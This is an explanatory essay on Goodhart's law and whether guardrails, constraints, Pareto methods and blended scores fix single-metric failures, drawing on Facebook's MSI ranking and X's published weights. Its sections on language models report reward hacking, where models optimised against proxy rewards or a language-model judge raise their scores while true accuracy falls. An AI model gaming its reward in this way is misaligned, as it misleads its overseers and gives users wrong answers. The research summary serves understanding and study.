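# Guardrails, constraints, Pareto methods and blended scores as remedies for single-metric failure, and whether they move the failure elsewhere

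## Why optimising one metric fails, and four ways of adding more

Organisations and computer systems often choose between options by comparing a number. A social network orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click on them. An AI laboratory trains a language model to get high scores from a second model that imitates human raters. Each of these numbers is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the *goal*. The goal is what the designers or users of a system actually want, and no available metric measures it completely.

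A metric can diverge from what it is meant to measure in ways that are hard to predict. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount a medical case in which researchers looked for the entries in a patient's record that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The records held billing codes for strokes, which patients get only by going to a doctor, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use health care.

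Such a gap matters most once a person or an algorithm starts to search for high values of the proxy. *Optimisation pressure* is the intensity of that search, measured, for example, by how many candidate answers a system draws before it keeps the best one, how long a training run lasts, or how many product changes a team tries. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines this pressure exactly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The paper adds to the proxy reward a bonus for acting randomly, with weight α, and defines the pressure as e^(−α). As α approaches 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the system comes to pursue the proxy alone.

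When a single metric fails, the usual response is to add others. People disagree about whether this reduces the damage or moves it elsewhere, and the answer depends a good deal on how the metric failed.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that when central banks targeted monetary measures that had a stable relation to inflation, the relation usually broke down. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version omits Goodhart's "tend to", but later experiments give some reason to keep that qualification.

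The law describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy values also picks lucky noise, as a basketball team would if it recruited on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- *Extremal*: hard selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
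- *Causal*: somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action itself breaks the link to the goal; a teacher who alters grades raises the metric and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another party with goals of its own exploits the metric, as in the perhaps legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

### The overoptimisation curve

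The best-known measurement of the effect in language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They wanted to track the goal and the proxy together as optimisation pressure increased, but collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much. In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would). They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against the proxies and recorded the gold score along the way.

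They applied pressure by two methods. In best-of-n sampling the system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's own parameters, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, the researchers tracked how far the output had moved from the original model's, as a distance d: the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The proxy score kept climbing with d. The gold score climbed too, then peaked and fell, and two simple formulas fit its path:

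- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α (unrelated to the bonus weight above) is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n formula is a parabola, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Bigger proxy models had a smaller β, and under reinforcement learning α hardly changed with proxy size, so a bigger proxy moved the peak further out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

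Noise alone would not produce the downturn. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy then brings an average gain in the goal equal to the goal's variance divided by the combined variance of goal and noise, or half a point if the two variances are equal. The goal rises more slowly than the proxy, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, which is true for answers of ordinary length, and keep rewarding length in answers far longer than those.

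Their gold score is a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters approve and what people want. However, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern with real answers, where best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, first improves and then declines as n grows.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample: a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant is wrong about the value of every option but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. For best-of-n and a family of related methods, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove under certain assumptions that the true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout,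 rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not a failure rate for deployed systems, but it is evidence against treating the fall as inevitable.

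The goal does not always improve before optimisation starts to harm it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on GSM8K with a second language model as judge. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the share of answers that the judge accepted went up wherever Wang logged it. In the worst pairing, acceptance rose from 62% to nearly 100% as accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. A much stronger judge accepted one solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

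Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers directly. The larger model then gained about five percentage points, so the judge's reward had caused its flat accuracy. The smaller model made no detectable gain under either reward. Stopping early is the obvious fix when accuracy rises and then falls, but it cannot help when accuracy never rises, as happened here under the judge's reward. This evidence is limited to small models on one dataset.

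### Four remedies

If one metric leaves out too much of the goal, it seems natural to measure more of it, and Thomas and Uminsky, among others, recommend using several metrics. Practitioners add metrics in four main ways.

A *guardrail metric* is one that a change does not have to improve but must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, a team testing a new feed design meant to increase engagement might refuse to launch it if user complaints rise by more than one per cent.

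A *constraint* is a limit on one metric that the optimiser must stay within while it maximises another. A common way to enforce it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty per unit of the constrained metric. The algorithm adjusts this penalty until the limit holds.

Pareto methods keep the metrics separate and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining options make up the *Pareto front*, and someone still has to choose among them.

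A *blended score* is a weighted sum of several predictions or rewards. Platforms use blended scores to rank items, and laboratories use them to train models. A blended score is one kind of *composite*, a single score computed from several proxies.

These four approaches overlap more than their names suggest. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) find that current language-model training uses both weighted sums and constraints to turn several rewards into the one number the optimiser works with. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that methods that return a family of Pareto options still train each model on a single combination of the rewards.

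### Where a metric can act

Two companies can both claim to "maximise engagement" and mean different things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. The paper grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large content platforms.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
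|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Targets for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
| Holdback objective | Team targets, usually over 6–12 months, from a comparison with users who did not receive the new features | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a feature, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
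| Value function objective | The order of items in the feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Guardrails apply to launch decisions. A blended score is used in the value function, which is the ranking formula. The core of this formula is typically a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and similar actions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Constraints can be added to the formula or to the procedure that tunes its weights. People use Pareto comparisons to choose between candidate versions of the formula.

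The level matters because the same metric is under more pressure at some levels than at others. A predicted survey answer in the ranking formula affects the order of items every time a user opens the feed, and people who post for a living have every reason to find out which posts it favours. In a launch review, the same survey result only screens the features that a team proposes. This puts much less pressure on the metric, so a bad one can go unexploited for a long time. But a test of one or two weeks will miss any harm that takes months to build up, and a team needs a holdback comparison to catch it. A company may also set a quality target at the top while its ranking formula contains no quality term, so nothing in the feed's ordinary ranking is designed to promote quality.

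### Relocation and reduction

Adding a metric can relocate the damage an optimiser does, reduce it, or do both, and people who argue about added metrics tend to confuse the two effects. *Relocation* means that the damage moves to a different quality, one that nobody measures or that the available metrics measure badly. *Reduction* means that the total loss, measured against the goal, becomes smaller, wherever the remaining loss falls.

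According to the research that Thomas and Uminsky summarise, targets for emergency department waiting times in England in the 2000s led some hospitals to leave patients in queues of ambulances outside, and some to put stretchers in hallways and count them as beds. Suppose the health service had responded by limiting ambulance queues, and the hospitals had moved those patients to the hallways. The harm would have moved with them, and it would have shrunk only if patients were better off on a hallway stretcher than in a parked ambulance. If the hospitals had instead hired more nurses, so that everyone waited less, the harm would have shrunk without moving elsewhere.

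An extra metric can also make matters worse. When Li and colleagues added a reward for brevity to a reward for correct answers, the combined score kept rising while correctness collapsed. Strictly speaking, the failure did not move elsewhere, because correctness was part of the score all along.

The two claims need different evidence. A single new exploit shows that the failure has moved, but not whether the total loss rose or fell. Showing that the loss fell requires a measure of the goal that the optimiser is not working on, such as the gold score in Gao's experiment or the answer key in Wang's. Platforms rarely have such a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant, who build their models with a single metric, remark in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics". If they are right, the old failures will recur in some form with more metrics, but this does not establish how large they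 will be.

### An example with four items

A small invented example shows what each remedy does. A platform has to fill the top slot in a user's feed, and it has two predictions for each candidate item, both on a scale from 0 to 10. E is predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, comments and time spent watching. S is the predicted answer to an *item-level survey*, a question put to users about one item, such as whether it was worth their time. A third number, V, is the item's true value to the user. V is the goal, but the platform has no access to it.

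| Item | E | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an outrage clip | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B, a friend's update | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C, a long explainer | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| D, a quiz built to win good survey answers (arrives later) | 8 | 8 | 3 |

At the start only A, B and C exist. A platform that maximises E fills the slot with A, which gives the user a value of 2. C would have given 8, so the user loses 6. Among these three items, the order by engagement is the reverse of the order by value. When D is added, the platform still chooses A because A still has the highest E.

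## Blended ranking scores and Facebook's 2018 change

The platform in the example can avoid the outrage clip if it ranks by E and S together. In a content feed, the weighted sum behind a blended score is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on the item, such as liking or commenting on it. Each w is the weight the platform gives that action.

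Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the feed, since doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. If a comment has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1, one extra percentage point of comment probability offsets a loss of 30 percentage points of like probability. Every comment gets the same weight, so a friend's congratulations on a new baby and an insult both count 30 unless somebody adds a term to distinguish them.

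In the example, if E has weight w and S has weight 1 − w (the formula works for scores out of 10 as well as for probabilities), A scores 3 + 7w, C scores 9 − 5w, and B scores 7 whatever the weight. B beats C when w is above 0.4 and beats A when w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights the platform therefore picks B, which is worth 7 to the user, and the loss against the best item falls from 6 to 1. Too much weight on S would do no harm either, because C would win and it is worth 8.

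D scores 8 at every weight, so B can no longer win, and D takes the slot for any w between 0.2 and 5/7 (about 0.71). With equal weights, the platform now shows D, which has a true value of 3, so the user loses 5. That is less than the 6 lost under engagement alone, but most of the blend's advantage is gone. If D's true value were 1, the blend would do worse than engagement alone. The platform could keep D from winning by cutting w below 0.2, but it has no reason to, because D scores higher than B on both of the platform's metrics.

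### The aims behind "meaningful social interactions"

In early 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a blended score called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. This is the best-documented case of a platform changing its blended score, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed many internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz describe two motives for the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

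Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly gave one reason for the change. He said research suggested that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, so the feed would favour friends and family over professional publishers. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall as a result.

The other motive was falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist admitted in a 2020 memo that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that the amount of video and other professional content was the cause.

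These motives are compatible, and the employee who explained the change in a training video cited both. But more comments would count as a success under either motive, so a rise in MSI could not show whether users were happier or just busier.

### How Facebook set the weights

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021) describes an internal note from December 2017 in which staff explained how they had chosen the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

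Staff combined the surveys with experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments. From these they estimated how many additional posts people would write in response to each kind of feedback. So the exchange rate between a comment and a like partly reflected what people said they valued and partly how much each one got them to post. The resulting points were:

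| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

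Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. With a like worth 1 point and a comment worth 30, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A friend's post about a political argument has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and ranks first. If the argument were among strangers, the closeness factor of 0.3 would reduce its score to 0.375, below the photo's. The closeness factor was therefore the part of the formula nearest to Zuckerberg's stated aim, but it did not lower the scores of arguments among friends.

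### Gains, harms and a change in what people posted

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a memo according to which content from close connections was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. They report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the feed among the gains.

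However, the weights did not suit every country. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September it was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were doing best. One of his examples was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November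 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties changed what they wrote. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers relayed an estimate from a Polish party's social media team that the new ranking had led it to shift from half positive and half negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. This corresponds to the arrival of D in the example. Facebook had chosen its weights using posts and comments from 2017, and some of the people who write posts then learned the weights' effects and wrote different posts.

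The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also report a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weaker evidence still because it covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking formula. The leaked documents also need some caution, since a former Facebook employee quoted in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* said that many of them are posts and comment threads by staff who had no part in the decisions. Still, the parties' accounts fit the click data, which did not depend on what anyone said about their own motives.

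### Repairs to individual weights

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the trouble to a term they called *downstream MSI*, which raised a post in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post partly because it was likely to start an argument among strangers.

In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health information limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so a large enough loss of engagement could block the fix. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 the company went further for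 civic content and removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares.

Facebook's weighting of the "angry" emoji is a smaller case with a clearer result. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates the fivefold weight on reactions to 2017, before MSI. One employee asked at the time whether it would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. According to Nieman Lab's summary (2021), Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 and then, in 2020, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change, so the old weight had apparently done harm without increasing engagement.

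Lowering a bad post's score was less reliable than correcting the weight that had raised it. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful, which was enough to push most such posts well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

### What the holdout tests could detect

Facebook also compared the new ranking with a holdout group. In a 2018 test, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A separate survey of 100,000 people compared recent MSI changes with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, add that the effects on satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance and on whether it showed people important to the user were either not significant or barely significant.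 The last result is especially awkward because the change was meant to bring people closer to friends and family.

These results count against both the official hopes for MSI and the strongest claims of harm. If Facebook divided the 100,000 people evenly between the two groups, the survey would probably have detected even a very small average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But an average can hide larger effects on a minority, and six months may be too short to show effects that build up slowly.

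The holdout comparison also misses any harm that reaches both groups equally, because it measures only the effect of ranking the available posts differently. When a Polish party writes more attacks, users in the holdout group can see them too. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users do not capture. Harm shared by both groups could partly explain why many users complained of worse feeds in the summer of 2018 while the holdout showed a slight gain in satisfaction, although complaints can rise over time for many other reasons.

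Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the change gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material than they would have otherwise. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that the company had tested three versions before the launch. If she is right, it is harder to attribute what followed to MSI alone. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the narrower charge when he said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of".

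### Many terms, nearly all of them engagement

MSI had many terms, but likes, reactions, comments, messages and reshares all measure engagement, so its failure doesn't show that using multiple metrics fails. Combining measures helps when their errors are unrelated, because the errors then tend to cancel out. A post that starts a fight gets more comments, angry reactions and reshares at the same time, so adding these together repeats the error instead of cancelling it. Apart from the closeness factor, little in the scoring distinguished warm conversations from hostile ones.

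The surveys did not fill this gap. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or of the comments on them. Respondents could say that a comment means more to them than a like, and this was probably true of the comments they had in mind. But a comment that the feed has selected for, or that a publisher has provoked, may not be worth the same 30 points.

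The failure moved from passive video watching, which Facebook set out to reduce, to public posts about politics and news. It is much less clear whether the total loss grew or shrank, since the gains in content from close friends were real and the only direct measurement of well-being found no difference. The case is therefore good evidence that a blend of similar metrics can be exploited, but weak evidence about blends that include quality or survey terms.

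### Negative weights in X's published code

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its formula than Facebook has, including the weights for actions that people take when they dislike a post. Twitter released its ranking code in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. The numbers were not stable. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays a reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes, twice the 27 likes implied by the first listing.

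The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes two features of the 2023 formula favorably. The high weight on negative feedback let users improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. The formula also appeared to leave out *dwell*, the time a user pauses over a post, and people pause over trashy content that they would never share.

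The company has since rebuilt the system around a single large model and published its code in several stages during 2026. In the notes to its May 15 release, X (2026) gives the same weighted sum as before and lists 15 predicted actions. Four are negative: marking a post as not interesting, muting its author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Dwell is now among the other 11. X also writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", but this applies to the inputs from which the model learns its predictions, not to the weights on those predictions. Machine Learning At Scale found a sum over 22 actions in the May code, with weights that engineers had tuned.

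The May notes contain no numerical weights. X published those in August, and Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that outside specialists had reviewed the code before its release. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author used AI to read the code, counts about sixty predictions and gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Dividing by the weight of a like puts the published figures on one scale:

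| Action | Facebook's MSI, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment or reply | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Report | none listed | −738 | −468 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because each platform predicts and counts actions differently. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, which is 40 times the weight of a like. This resembles Facebook's closeness factor but applies only to the reply term.

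JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. People were therefore wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of replying to a post and a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting it, the reply term adds 0.25 and the report term subtracts about 0.12, so the post's score still rises.

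That example also shows the limit of negative weights. They add evidence that MSI's points lacked, but only from people who block, mute or report a bad post. Someone who argues with it instead raises the score. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users use such ranking controls, so there is much less behaviour from which to predict negative reactions than positive ones.

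X adjusts the sum before the final ranking. According to JOPR, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%. X has also withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to keep spammers from learning how to avoid them. Publishing the other weights carries a similar risk, since posters can now look up how much a reply counts relative to a like.

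Even a complete list of weights would not show which posts the model predicts people will reply to. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political slant now lies in those learned predictions, because the model has learned from past attention and provocative material attracts a lot of it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) provides some evidence from the feed itself, in a study of 715 X users who filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts that user had chosen to follow, and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. They attribute this to the emphasis on engagement, and participants were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. But the comparison covers the whole system, so it does not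 separate the effect of the reply weight from that of the learned predictions or of the way X selects candidate posts.

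## Adding quality, survey and well-being terms to the score

The negative weights in X's formula rely on the few people who mute, block or report. Platforms have two other ways to add something besides engagement to the score. A *quality term*, also called an integrity term, rates the item regardless of the viewer, for instance on how informative it is or how likely it is to be spam. A *survey term* predicts how a particular viewer would answer a survey about the item, as S does in the four-item example.

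### From a small sample to a score for every post

Platforms can't ask people about every post, so they start with a sample. For a quality term, paid raters typically label some items according to written guidelines. For a survey term, the platform asks a small random share of users about an item they have just seen. Engineers train a model on these labels or answers to make a prediction for every candidate item. They then add that prediction to the weighted sum like any other.

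Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used item-level surveys. That may overstate how common the practice is, since the workshop was about such signals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive", and lists noisy answers and the risk of annoying users among the obstacles. Surveys are attractive mainly because they sample users at random. A small minority of users often does most of the liking and commenting, so engagement data mostly describe that minority. A random survey can also reach people who scroll without liking or commenting.

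Each step adds error, because an answer may not match what the item was worth to the person, and the model may predict the answer badly. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions explain only 4% of the variation in answers. If the relation is linear, an item whose prediction is two standard deviations above average has an expected answer 0.4 standard deviations above average. Suppose answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the item's true value to the user (an invented figure), and the model learns about value only through the answers. The expected gain in value is then 0.2 standard deviations.

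A gain of that size is still worth having if it applies to every item in every feed. The correlation of 0.2 may also understate the model's accuracy, because a single answer depends partly on mood, which no model can predict. But well-calibrated predictions with this correlation vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. The term therefore needs a large weight to change the order of the feed, and that weight also amplifies its errors.

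Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such predictor. The company asks randomly chosen users to rate how well a short video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5, and trains a small model to predict whether the rating will be high. When Meta's earlier rule of thumb classed a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that share to 63.2%, so users still disagree with more than a third of its matches.

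The survey model's inputs include the main ranking model's engagement predictions. This makes sense when survey answers are scarce, but the survey prediction may then share MSI's weakness and be too high for a video that starts fights, unless the survey model's other inputs reveal the problem.

### Effects on retention

Retention means users keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by daily active users. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care about retention more than anything else and would generally give up substantial engagement for it. A quality term that reduces clicks can therefore still be worth adding if it improves retention.

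Facebook tested this by giving a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show adverts) had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them). After two years they were less active overall than users with the full formula. YouTube lowered the scores of videos that its systems classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

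A plausible explanation is that a misleading headline wins a click today but disappoints the reader, who then comes back a little less often. Neither experiment isolated that mechanism. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the quality terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter. YouTube's watch time took about that long to recover, and Facebook's reversal may have taken much longer. Few such experiments are public, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the two-year decline.

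There was less public evidence for survey terms. In 2024 several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention and that others did not, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation. Meta has since published some. It tested its interest predictor on more than 10 million users and reported 5.2% more engagement and better retention, though it gave no figure for retention.

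Another team at Meta designed a survey question to predict return visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared it with two more familiar questions, collecting at least 58,000 answers to each across 18 countries. They then checked how much each answer helped a model predict whether the user would watch videos again the next day.

| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
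|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How far it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more like it | 83.0% |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. The team trained a second model to predict p, the probability that a user would say they were likely to return, and used it to adjust the ranking score:

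- if p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α;
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β(0.38 − p);
- for anything in between, the score stays the same.

They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the demoted videos would be ones the viewer really would not return for. By the same reckoning, about 40% of the demotions are mistakes, although the penalty is small for videos just under the threshold. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.36%. (The paper labels these changes as per cent in one place and as percentage points in another.)

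People can return more often without being better off. Someone trying to spend less time on an app could truthfully answer that they are very likely to come back. The "worth your time" question is closer to what users value, yet it added nothing to the next-day prediction. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits may therefore end up with a survey term that measures habit as much as value, which is the weakness it was trying to correct in engagement. Users' average answers to the two questions for the same type of content did correlate, at 0.63. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results alone do not establish longer-run value to users.

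### Effects on what people see and how they judge it

Some of Facebook's own tests come closer to users' judgement. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company added predictions of users' "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also built a model that predicts dislike from small negative signals, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. According to a 2022 analysis, adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reports that a post led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

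People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. *USM* (2024) proposes collecting more negative feedback through surveys in the feed and adding predictions of that feedback to the ranking.

In both of its tests, Facebook measured something other than the quantity it had added to the score, so the improvement was more than a model doing well on its own training target. That explanation is harder to rule out for the 2026 interest predictor. Meta reports 5.4% more high ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones, but these ratings are apparently answers to the same question it used to train the model. Violations of the platform's rules, a separate measure, fell by only 0.34%.

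YouTube makes similar claims that outsiders cannot check. It says long-term viewer satisfaction is one of its algorithm's two goals, and it lists satisfaction surveys among its recommendation signals. Search Engine Journal quotes Todd Beaupré of YouTube as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. According to PPC Land's *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts*, the YouTube documents it examined give no relative weights, so the surveys could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

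### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could in principle go further and rank only by stated preference, or what users say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated such a feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had picked and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each of these, then made a third feed from the ten posts each user rated highest.

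Twitter's algorithm picked posts that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The stated-preference feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, and users felt happier reading it.

The new feed showed users fewer posts from the other party and fewer attacks on their own party, but about as many attacks on the other party. Part of the harm had moved from angry posts that users disliked to one-sided posts that they liked. Many posts were tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. Milli and colleagues then tried a small change, breaking ties in favor of posts that weren't hostile to the other party instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing users more from their own side.

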